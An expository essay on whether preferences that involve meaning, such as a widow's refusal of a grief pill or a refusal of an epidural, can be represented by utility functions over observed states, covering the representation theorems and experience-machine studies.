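# Whether human preferences can be represented as utility functions over observed world states

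## Preferences, utility functions and observed states

In decision theory and economics, a *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists use these functions to model what people choose, and philosophers use them to work out what it would be rational to choose. The numbers are easy to assign when the outcomes are easy to count, such as sums of money. Assigning them is harder when a person wants a painful experience because of its *meaning*, that is, what she takes the experience to express, achieve or be part of. An observer may record every sign of her pain without learning what the experience means to her.

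A widow who sleeps badly, weeps and has no appetite might refuse a pill that would end all of this today, even if it would not weaken her love for her husband or her memory of him, and even if she would come to feel the same relief in six months without it. Menand (2010) invented this pill in *Head Case*, a *New Yorker* essay on whether psychiatry can be a science, and asked whether readers would take it. One reader passed the question on to AskPhilosophers, a website on which philosophers answer the public. Greenberg (2010) replied that he would take the pill without hesitation, but that most of the people he had discussed it with were disinclined to and even found the idea troubling. His conversations with friends and family are poor evidence of how common refusal is, but they show that people disagree about whether to take the pill.

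Similarly, a woman in labour may turn down an epidural, an injection that numbs the lower half of the body, because she wants to feel herself give birth. In HealthXchange's *I was curious to see if I could bear labour pain*, a birth doula (a trained companion who supports women through labour) gives this as one reason clients refuse; others are afraid of needles. Some women in *Do women prefer caesarean sections?* (2021), a review of qualitative studies, called labour pain beautiful, or "worth suffering". The widow and the woman in labour both prefer the more painful option, and neither has misunderstood the options.

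### What a person ranks

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option against another, all things considered. If the widow considers only comfort, she ranks the pill first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a ranking with respect to a single aspect a partial preference. If she considers everything she cares about, she ranks the pill second, and a utility function has to match this total preference. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, holds that economists always have total preferences in mind. Erik Angner disagrees in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), arguing that economics needs no explicit definition of preference. Either way, the widow's case requires total preferences, because a ranking that left out what she feels she owes her husband would put the pill in the wrong place.

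An *outcome* is whatever the utility function assigns a number to, and whoever builds the function decides how much an outcome includes. Economists commonly model people as ranking bundles of goods, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. The description "a birth without an epidural" also leaves out too much, because the same woman may rank it first if she expects to feel the birth as her own achievement and last if she expects only to endure it.

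The *world state* is everything that is the case at one moment. On the night of the birth, it includes the readings on the monitor, the woman's pain and her thoughts about the pain. It excludes past events, which belong to a *history*, a sequence of world states over time. The widow's marriage is therefore part of her history, and tonight's world state includes only the traces it left in photographs and in her memory.

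No one observes the whole state of the world. The *observed state* is the part that a given observer can record, and a *latent variable* is something that a person's preferences depend on but the observed state leaves out. John Wentworth, who works on how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want, argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that most of what people value is latent even relative to their own senses. Eyes and ears take in light and sound, from which a person infers the presence of trees, cars and other people. She can infer wrongly, as when a smiling face turns out to be a fixed grimace.

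### Two observers

What can be observed depends on the observer. An outsider with a camera and a heart monitor can record that the widow weeps and that the pill is still on the table, but not what she feels or thinks. Outsiders can, however, judge fairly well how much something hurts. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes a study in which an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 colonoscopy patients every 60 seconds during the procedure. The average of the worst estimate and the final one correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later verdicts. The study has no bearing on what pain means to the person in pain, and a colonoscopy presumably means very little to the patient.

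A person has evidence about herself that no camera has. Steele and Stefánsson (2015), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, single out introspection when they contrast the first-person and third-person views of how someone sees a decision. But she may be wrong about the world. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of wanting to have climbed Everest, rather than merely to believe that you have. A true memory of the summit and a perfect false one give a person the same observed state, but she prefers the life with the true one. Wentworth makes the same point about wanting other people to be happy and not just to look happy. Someone may also hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living well, and never find out. In that case, neither her own observations nor an outsider's include what she cares about.

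Introspection is also a poor guide to future feelings. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. People with ordinary memories do better, but Kahneman and Thaler (2006), in *Anomalies*, review research in which such people also mispredict what they will enjoy. A woman who decides about an epidural before her first labour is partly guessing how she will feel.

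### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Suppose the widow could also take a half dose, which would take the edge off her grief. She ranks no pill first, the half dose second and the full dose last. A utility function *u* represents this ranking if, for any two options A and B,

u(A) > u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B.

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Utility is *ordinal* when only the order of the numbers counts, and any change that keeps their order gives an equally good function. The gap of 98 in the second set doesn't measure anything about the widow.

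Utility is *cardinal* when the sizes of the differences count too. The usual way to get at them is through gambles. Offer the widow a choice between the half dose for certain and a lottery that gives her no pill with probability *p* and the full dose with probability 1 − *p*. Set the utility of no pill at 1 and of the full dose at 0. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.8, then the half dose must have the same utility as the lottery:

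u(half dose) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The step from the full dose to the half dose (0.8) is now four times the step from the half dose to no pill (0.2). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet certain conditions has a utility function of this sort. A theorem that derives the existence of a utility function from conditions on preferences is called a *representation theorem*.

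The zero and the unit of a cardinal scale remain arbitrary, as they do for temperature. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, gives the exact rule: if *u* represents someone's preferences over gambles, then so does every function

u′(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a greater than 0,

and no others do. With a = 10 and b = 50 the widow's three options get 60, 58 and 50, and the ratio of the steps is still four to one. Squaring the original numbers gives 1, 0.64 and 0. The order survives and the ratio does not, so the squares are a good ordinal utility function for her and a bad cardinal one.

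### Utility, pleasure and well-being

For Jeremy Bentham in 1789, "utility" referred to pleasure and pain, and economists long assumed that people preferred whatever gave them more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure well enough, and that economists should settle for the order of preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice alone. Most economists did not fully accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but utility had become a summary of people's preferences, which economists infer from what people choose. Moscati (2011) complicates this history in *On the Notion of Measurement in Utility Theory*, arguing that some of the founders, such as Jevons and Walras, fit neither the ordinal nor the cardinal camp because they understood measurement as finding a ratio to a unit. Kahneman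 and colleagues call the modern notion *decision utility* and Bentham's *experienced utility*. The widow's refusal is just a ranking in terms of decision utility, but it looks like a mistake in terms of experienced utility, at least for the next six months.

So a high number for grieving does not show that grieving is good for her. Broome complains that economists, and now philosophers, use "utility" both for what represents a person's preferences and for how well off the person is, and confuse the two. Cardinal numbers make this confusion tempting. If they measured benefit, one unit of benefit for certain would be as good for someone as an even chance of two units or none, and Broome finds it quite plausible that the safe option is better. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already noted in 1951 that one could square von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale and describe the same behaviour as maximising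 the expected square root of the new numbers. The widow's ratio of four to one therefore describes how she would gamble over the pill, and one step need not do her four times as much good as the other.

Another economist, John Harsanyi, argued the opposite, that these utilities express how important a person's various goals are to her. Broome thinks this argument relies on the meaning of a word, though he grants that Harsanyi had a better argument available.

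Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. Few of them would count every desire, since people have preferences about strangers, justice and tradition that may have little to do with their own good. The widow may refuse the pill out of loyalty while believing that this will leave her worse off. A utility function that ranks refusal first would still represent her preference correctly.

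### Three questions about representation

Someone who says that no number could capture a widow's grief may be answering no to any of three questions:

1. Does any utility function fit the person's preferences?
2. Does one fit that depends only on the observed state?
3. Could anyone find that function from evidence?

Whether a utility function can represent a person's preferences depends on the pattern of those preferences, regardless of what they are about. For the widow's three options, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 are enough, assigned from most to least preferred. The definition of a utility function allows a painful outcome to get the highest number. But no utility function can represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's.

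A function that depends only on the observed state is much harder to find, because it must give the same number to any two outcomes that look the same to the observer. Suppose that the woman in labour prefers a birth that she feels as an achievement to one that she merely endures, and that camera and monitor would record the two identically. A function of the outsider's record must give both births the same number, while a function over full world states can give them different ones. If the observer is the woman herself, she can tell the two births apart, but an observer of her own experience still could not tell the true memory of Everest from the false one. The answer therefore depends on who the observer is and whose preferences are being represented. For somebody who wanted only the feeling of having climbed Everest, a function of her feelings would be enough.

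Even where a suitable utility function exists, it may be impossible to identify from the evidence. If two women refuse an epidural, an observer cannot tell from the refusals which of them wants to feel the birth and which is afraid of the needle. A further choice might distinguish them, for instance if the hospital offered equally strong pain relief without an injection. Menand's pill avoids this ambiguity because it changes grief but leaves love and memory alone. Real drugs are less selective. *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* (2023) describes a trial of naltrexone, which researchers hoped would reduce yearning in people whose grief does not ease, and warns that the drug would probably also dull their sense of closeness to the living. A widow who refused naltrexone might therefore be protecting her friendships rather than her grief.

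Some preferences would not show up in any record of a person's choices, however long. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of people her actions will never affect. Nothing she does will show how much she values it. Asking her to rank possible worlds directly introduces another error. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of different worlds, in some of which a genocide is happening out of sight. She notices the genocide only when a picture happens to include a news report of mass graves, and she ranks that world low, so the system concludes that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

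## Checking that a utility function exists

A person's ranking of a finite list of outcomes can be represented by a utility function if the ranking meets two conditions. *Completeness* requires that, of any two outcomes, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C.

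### Finite lists of outcomes

We can build the function by counting. Suppose a pregnant woman most prefers the birth she has planned, without an epidural. She is indifferent between a birth with an epidural and a birth with gas and air (a milder, inhaled painkiller), and she ranks an emergency caesarean last. Each outcome's utility is the number of outcomes on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. The planned birth gets 4, the births with an epidural and with gas and air get 3 each, and the caesarean gets 1.

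The same method works for any finite list. If she prefers A to B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. A is also at least as good as itself, but B is not at least as good as A, so A has the higher count. If she is indifferent between A and B, both are at least as good as exactly the same outcomes, so their counts are equal. Completeness ensures that every pair falls under one of these cases. Conversely, a ranking that is incomplete or intransitive has no utility function of this kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes.

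People's preferences may violate either condition. Completeness fails when someone cannot compare two options, and transitivity can fail when small increases in pain add up. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with an implanted device that has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, which adds a negligible amount of pain and earns him $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He prefers each increase to staying where he is, but he may end up in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. His preferences are then circular, so no utility function can represent them.

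Without the money the problem is milder. The man cannot tell setting 500 from setting 501, so he is indifferent between them, though he is far from indifferent between 0 and 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a repair for such cases, which is to let him prefer A to B exactly when

u(A) − u(B) > δ,

where δ is the smallest difference he can notice.

The best-known argument that a rational person avoids cyclic preferences is the *money pump*. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap, can end up with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that a swap to a preferred option is always worth some amount of money. A widow with cyclic preferences among ways of mourning might refuse to pay to switch between them. She would then lose no money, but no utility function could represent her preferences.

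### A ranking with no utility function

A utility function can exist even when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Utility Maximization 2*, Mark Dean's lecture notes on microeconomics, shows how to assign utilities one at a time if the outcomes can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Each new outcome ranks somewhere among the earlier ones, and there is always another number between any two to give it.

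The method breaks down when outcomes vary continuously, since no list contains every point on a line. Suppose that a mourner ranks her possible evenings by meaning and uses comfort only to break ties. Let *m* stand for how much an evening means to her and *c* for how comfortable it is, where both can be any real number within some range. She prefers (m, c) to (m′, c′) exactly when

m > m′, or m = m′ and c > c′.

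This is a *lexical* (or lexicographic) ranking, so called because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. It is complete and transitive, but it has no utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu gave an example of this kind in 1954, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose that a utility function *u* does fit, and consider only two levels of comfort, 1 and 2.
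2. At every level of meaning *m*, she prefers the more comfortable evening, so u(m, 2) > u(m, 1). There is a gap between these two numbers.
3. If m′ is greater than m, she prefers even the uncomfortable evening at m′ to the comfortable one at m, so u(m′, 1) > u(m, 2). The gap for m′ therefore lies wholly above the gap for m, and no two gaps overlap.
4. Every gap contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), and since the gaps do not overlap, each level of meaning has a fraction of its own.
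5. One can put all the fractions in a list, but not all the real numbers. There are too few fractions to go round, so *u* cannot exist.

Finance textbooks have missed this. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* criticises Fama and Miller for asserting that completeness and transitivity always suffice.

The proof about the mourner's ranking works only if meaning comes in as many degrees as there are points on a line. If she distinguishes only eleven grades of meaning m, from 0 to 10, and comfort c runs from 0 to 1, then u = 2m + c represents her ranking exactly, because each step up in meaning adds 2 and comfort adds at most 1. People probably can't distinguish infinitely many grades of meaning, so a function like this may represent most real mourners' rankings.

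She also has to prefer the slightest gain in meaning to any amount of comfort, which makes her ranking discontinuous. Take a series of uncomfortable evenings (c = 1) whose meaning shrinks towards *m* without reaching it. She prefers every one of them to a comfortable evening (c = 2) with meaning *m*. But she ranks the evening that the series approaches, with meaning *m* and comfort 1, below the comfortable one. A *continuous* ranking has no such jumps, and Dean proves that every complete, transitive and continuous ranking of this sort of space has a utility function. The proof assigns numbers to a list of outcomes spread densely through the space and uses them to assign numbers to the rest. A mourner who would give up a trace of meaning for a night without agony could well have a continuous ranking.

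If her ranking is lexical and continuous in both dimensions, a single number can't represent it, but a pair of numbers can, with the second number used only to break ties in the first. Other rankings are harder to describe. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) imagines someone entering heaven who may choose a whole number as the happiness of each of infinitely many days. Plausibly, one such life is better than another if it is happier on all but finitely many days. Given any list of these lives, one can construct a life better than all of them by making day *n* happier than any of the first *n* days in the first *n* lives. But any set of real numbers without a highest member contains a list that eventually passes every member, so no assignment of real numbers can match the order of the lives.

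### Preferences over gambles

An ordinal utility function cannot guide anyone through a risky choice. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the average of 2.5 for an even chance of 0 and 5. Change the 5 to a 10, which leaves the order of the outcomes as it was, and the second gamble wins. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which the previous section mentioned, gives the conditions under which averages make sense. It applies to preferences over *lotteries*, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities, and includes lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. There are four conditions:

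- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some probability *p* at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that yields B with probability *p* and C otherwise is at least as good as one that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise.

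Her preferences meet all four exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that she ranks lotteries by their *expected utility*, the sum of the prizes' utilities, each multiplied by that prize's probability.

A gamble gives the epidural its number, as it did for the widow's half dose. Set the planned birth at 1 and the emergency caesarean at 0, and suppose the pregnant woman is indifferent between a birth with an epidural and a lottery with a 70% chance of the planned birth and a 30% chance of the caesarean. (The percentages are invented.) Then

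u(epidural) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

This number determines her preferences between options she has never considered. Suppose one hospital offers a 90% chance of the planned birth and a 10% chance of a caesarean, for an expected utility of 0.9. Another offers a 60% chance of the planned birth and a 40% chance of an epidural, for an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. If she meets the four conditions, she narrowly prefers the first hospital.

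Continuity rules out some preferences that a counting function can represent. Suppose a widow ranks mourning her husband in comfort first, mourning him in discomfort second and forgetting him last, and would not accept any risk of forgetting him for the sake of comfort. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit her ranking of the three outcomes, but no utility function fits her choices between gambles. If comfort scores 1 and forgetting scores 0, a gamble that gives her comfort but carries a risk *p* of forgetting has an expected utility of 1 − *p*. She refuses this gamble for every *p* above zero, so mourning in discomfort must score at least 1. But it must also score less than 1, because she prefers mourning in comfort.

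It is unclear whether people have preferences like this. Many say they would never risk their lives for $10, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Likewise, the widow may drive to a shop for a better supper even though a crash could destroy her memory. Either she has not thought about the risk or her refusal is less absolute than she believes.

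Independence has a famous counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the lotteries pay as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because it is certain, and L3 to L4, because they may win nothing either way. If they maximised expected utility, the first preference would require

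0.34·u($2,400) > 0.01·u($0) + 0.33·u($2,500),

and the second would require the reverse. No utilities for the sums of money satisfy both. One response is that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a different and worse outcome than simply winning nothing. A woman in labour might feel the same about a caesarean that she could have avoided. Whether this response is legitimate depends on how finely one may describe outcomes.

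### Savage's acts, states and consequences

Most decisions, unlike lotteries, do not come with given probabilities. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. In this framework, a *state* is one way that things outside a person's control might be, so it is narrower than a world state, which includes everything. A *consequence* is an outcome, and an *act* is a rule that assigns a consequence to every state.

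Suppose the widow finds a letter that makes her wonder whether her husband was faithful. She has to decide about the pill without knowing:

| Act | He was faithful | He was not |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill | grief for a faithful man (1) | grief for a man who deceived her (0) |
| Take the pill | relief (0.6) | relief (0.6) |

The expected utility of an act *f* is the sum, over all states *s*, of

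u(f(s)) × P(s).

If she believes with probability 0.9 that he is faithful, refusing the pill has an expected utility of 0.9 and taking it has 0.6. She would take the pill if that probability fell below 0.6.

Savage's theorem recovers such probabilities from choices. Suppose the widow would rather win a prize if her husband was faithful than win it if a coin lands heads. If she values the prize equally in either case, she thinks his faithfulness more likely than heads. When her preferences satisfy Savage's six axioms, they determine a single probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. The most disputed axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, is related to independence. It requires a person comparing two acts to ignore any state in which both have the same consequence.

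Meaning is harder to reconcile with another axiom, *state neutrality*, which requires a consequence to be equally good in whichever state it occurs. "Relief" fails this test if the widow would be ashamed to stop grieving for a faithful man but glad to stop grieving for a deceiver. The remedy is to split relief into two consequences, "relief from grief for a faithful man" and "relief from grief for a deceiver". But Savage's theorem also requires preferences over every possible act, where an act is any assignment of consequences to states. One such act would give her relief from grief for a faithful man in the state in which he was unfaithful. It is hard to see how she could have a preference about this contradiction. Including more meaning in the consequences creates more of these impossible acts.

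### Preferences over propositions

Richard Jeffrey avoided the impossible acts by giving up the division into acts, states and consequences. In his theory a person ranks *propositions*, such as "I give birth without an epidural", and acts are simply the propositions that she can make true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. If a proposition *p* can be true in several mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂ and so on, which together cover every possibility, then its desirability is the average of theirs:

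Des(p) = Des(p₁) × P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂) × P(p₂ | p) + …

Here P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given that *p* is true. Suppose the woman thinks that if she gives birth without an epidural, she has a 75% chance of feeling the birth as an achievement (desirability 1) and a 25% chance of merely enduring it (desirability 0.2). The desirability of giving birth without one is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8.

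Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition can be divided further. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) illustrates this with one of Savage's own examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and then might drown, so how good the swim is depends on how likely these things are. Under these axioms, an achievement in the delivery room is not a final outcome either, since its value may depend on whether the woman will still be proud of it in a year.

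The theory replaces independence with an *averaging* axiom: if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" must rank between them, or level with both if they are equally good. This is a much weaker requirement, because the propositions keep the probabilities that the person actually gives them, so she never has to imagine a coin toss that decides whether her husband was faithful. A further axiom, *impartiality*, ensures that different tests of whether two propositions are equally probable agree. It is harder to justify, as Jeffrey admitted: "The axiom is there because we need it." Broome replies that one of Savage's axioms is no easier to justify.

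The price is a less definite utility function. A ranking that fits *U* also fits

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

for suitable constants, as long as the probabilities change to match. Take U′ = 2U / (U + 1), which is allowed if nothing in the ranking scores −1 or lower. Scores of 0, 0.7 and 1 become 0, 0.82 and 1. A proposition that was equally likely to turn out at 0 or at 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because the good result now has a probability of two thirds. The same ranking may thus belong to a woman who cares a good deal about avoiding an epidural or to a more optimistic woman who cares less. To separate them, one needs further evidence about what each of them believes. The ambiguity disappears for someone whose utilities have no upper or lower limit.

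Jeffrey's formula also treats evidence as a cause. Suppose that widows who loved their husbands refuse the pill more often than those who did not. If a widow wants to have loved her husband, "I refuse the pill" is then good news, and the formula raises its desirability even though refusing cannot change the past. Broome finds the same fault in a case where two similar people each decide whether to cooperate. He concludes that the theory may be wrong about what to do but works well as an account of which events would be good. If so, it can still describe how much the widow values her grief, even where it is wrong about whether she should take the pill.

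### Utility without complete physical descriptions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski uses Jeffrey's framework to argue against a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, a utility function assigns a number to each complete physical description of the universe, and a computer program could calculate that number to any required accuracy. Such a function would have to identify grief from the positions of particles before it could assign grief a value. Demski proposes assigning utility directly to events that a person can think about, such as "I grieve for my husband", without assuming any underlying complete descriptions. He finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

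His main example is a button that someone may press on any day. Pressing it at some point is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that reads the history of the universe day by day will find a press if there is one. If there is none, it will search forever, because no finite number of days rules out a later press. So no program can compute this utility function. But a person can calculate her expected utility from just the probability that she will ever press the button. Suppose this probability starts at one half, with the chance of a press halving from each day to the next. Her expected utility is then 0. After one day without a press, the probability of ever pressing falls to one third and the expected utility to about −3.3. She can keep updating these numbers without examining the whole history.

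A critic who reviewed Demski's essay thought this proved too little. Jeffrey's framework does not specify the language in which a person frames propositions, or how their desirabilities should change as she learns. Moving to events also does not always make the calculations possible. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on the day the program halts, if it ever does. We can compute the chance that the button is pressed on any given day, but not the chance that it is ever pressed. The critic also pointed to another formal theory that handles changing descriptions of the world and keeps the utility function.

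A simpler reply is that anyone who has a utility function over complete descriptions can average it to get a desirability for every event with positive probability, and the results will obey Jeffrey's formula. Demski later granted that he had made the reductive view more extreme than necessary, and that without the demand for computability the view would still treat utility as a function of whole worlds. His argument therefore doesn't rule out such a function if it need not be computable. The button example also requires an endless future. If a widow keeps putting off scattering her husband's ashes, a finite record will show whether she scattered them before she died.

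### Whether preferences come first

People usually value these theorems as a justification for maximising expected utility. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls this their main significance, since they derive the principle from modest conditions on preference. Easwaran doubts that the derivation runs in the right direction. If the widow's utilities only summarise her preferences, then "maximise expected utility" gives her no advice. If her choices depart from the utilities assigned to her, that shows only that the assignment was wrong.

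Easwaran starts instead with beliefs and utilities as real features of a person's mind and derives preferences from them. A person should prefer an act that turns out better in every state. She should be indifferent to a trade-off that adds some utility in one state and removes the same amount in an equally probable one. Chains of such steps yield every preference that expected utility theory requires, and some that it does not. Easwaran does not claim to have refuted the orthodox view. His approach allows a utility to explain a choice, so the widow can refuse the pill *because* grieving matters more to her than relief. But someone then has to say what gives grieving a utility of 0.8 rather than 0.6 before she has chosen anything, and the representation theorems were a way to avoid that question.

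The mathematics does not limit what an outcome can contain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem holds for any finite set of outcomes, whether they are heart-rate readings, whole lives or grief for a particular man. Suppose a modeller describes a woman's experience of giving birth by her heart-rate readings, which cannot distinguish an achievement from an ordeal. She may then seem to rank the same outcome both above and below an epidural, although her preferences over the births themselves are complete and transitive. Savage's framework requires consequences to specify everything that matters to her, and Johanna Thoma, a philosopher of economics, describes the outcomes in a decision table as "the possible outcomes I care about". The modeller therefore has to know what the woman cares about before any of the theorems can apply to her.

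## Testing whether the observed state is enough

Suppose that a utility function *u* over full outcomes represents a widow's preferences, and that an observer can record only part of each outcome. Let O(x) stand for the observed state that the observer would record in outcome *x*. We want a function *v* that assigns numbers to observed states, so that v(O(x)) represents her preferences as well as u(x) does. Such a function exists exactly when she is indifferent between any two outcomes that look the same to the observer. The proof has two halves:

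1. Suppose *v* exists, and outcomes *x* and *y* look the same. Then O(x) = O(y), so v(O(x)) = v(O(y)). Since *v* represents her preferences, she is indifferent between *x* and *y*.
2. Suppose instead that she is indifferent between all outcomes that look the same. Then *u* has a single value for all the outcomes behind any one observed state *o*. Let v(o) be that value. Now v(O(x)) = u(x) for every outcome, so *v* represents everything that *u* represents, including her preferences over gambles.

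A single strict preference between two outcomes that look the same therefore rules out *v*, however sensible the rest of her ranking is. The result also depends on which outcomes are on the list. If nobody ever faked a smile, a function of smiles might be enough for someone who wants others to be happy. Better instruments can also help, because fewer pairs of outcomes look the same to an observer who records more. A ranking that fails the test with only a camera may pass once a brain scanner is added, and any ranking that already passed will still pass.

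### Two mourners

Two cousins weep at a man's funeral, embrace his widow and offer her the same condolences. One is grieving, while the other feels nothing and hopes for a share of the estate. The widow would prefer both to be sincere, but a camera would record the same scene if they were, so no utility function over the camera's record can represent her preference. A longer recording might reveal the second cousin's insincerity if he stopped calling once the estate was settled, but it would record a history rather than a single state.

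The widow can't directly observe her cousins' feelings either. If the second cousin acts well enough, the widow's experience of the funeral is the same whether the cousin's grief is real or feigned, so a function of her experience can't represent her preference either. But she can usually tell whether she herself is weeping or pretending to weep, so a preference for grieving sincerely herself may pass the test when she is the observer, even though it fails when the observer is a camera.

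Someone might reply that she wants only the comfort of the cousins' company. To check, one could ask her to compare a funeral with two sincere cousins to one where she never discovers the pretence. If she is indifferent, the reply is right about her.

### The experience machine

The best-known case of this kind is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It could give a person any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, she would enter for the rest of her life and forget having done so. Other people could use machines too, so she would not need to stay out to help them. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and philosophers have long used the case against theories that only a person's mental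 states contribute to her well-being. The case also bears on preferences, whether or not satisfying them is good for anyone.

Refusing the machine does not by itself show that a function of experience fails, because life in the machine feels better than ordinary life. Perhaps the person who refuses just dislikes uninterrupted success. But suppose that she would accept the same wonderful experiences if they were real. Her preferences are then:

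- an ordinary real life over a wonderful life in the machine
- a wonderful real life over an ordinary real life

By transitivity, she prefers the wonderful real life to the wonderful life in the machine. These two lives feel exactly the same, so no function of her experience can represent her preferences.

Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's case to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would.

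According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused in Weijers's study rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. These refusals are weak evidence that people care about more than their experiences, since a person who expects a breakdown also expects different experiences. Other people mentioned responsibilities to their families. A mother who refuses for her children's sake cares about something outside her own experience. Her answer is relevant here because a preference takes everything into account, although critics of Nozick's argument set such answers aside because they concern morality and not well-being.

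### Reversing the status quo

People may also refuse the machine because they dislike leaving the life they have. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that this *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, best explains the usual refusal. In 1994, the legal scholar Adam Kolber had suggested testing for this by asking people to imagine that they are already in the machine.

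Felipe De Brigard tried this on undergraduates, with 24 in each group. In his scenario, a stranger tells the student that her whole life has been a computer program and offers to unplug her. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 50% when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 13% when told they were in a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% and leaves out the prison, which makes the reversal's effect look much larger than it was. Comparing the 54% with Weijers's 84% is fairer, although those figures come from different samples and different stories.

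Leaving the machine also means losing everyone you know. The philosopher Basil Smith made this objection to De Brigard's experiment, and it may explain why half the students turned down Monaco. Either way, the students were comparing a familiar life with an unfamiliar one, and the two would feel different. Their answers weaken the evidence that people value reality, but do not show that anyone is indifferent between a real life and a machine life that feel the same.

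Weijers tried to design a case in which neither option was the status quo. He asked students to advise a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55% said he should choose the machine. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes 16 points of the 40-point rise from Nozick's case to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the two lives. Weijers concluded that his version gives no strong evidence for or against theories that make well-being a matter of mental states.

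In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that Boris would enjoy himself much more in the machine. Someone can value reality and still give it up for enough pleasure. De Brigard's results fit this explanation, since 87% stayed in the machine when their real life was in prison, but only 50% when it was in Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy and live equally long in either life. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality for him. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or assumed that the machine was safer or more pleasant.

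Rowland did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which was a serious mistake according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The omission matters here because if people were indifferent between the lives, a function of experience could represent their preferences. Rowland replies that people with no preference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. But people with no preference might not split evenly, because some might tick "reality" as the more respectable answer. The written explanations are better evidence, since most of them described reality as mattering in itself. Still, equally happy lives can contain different experiences, and participants were asked what would be best for Boris, which may differ from what they want for themselves. The philosophers Roger Crisp and Eden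 Lin describe the exact comparison needed, between two lives with identical experiences, only one of which is real.

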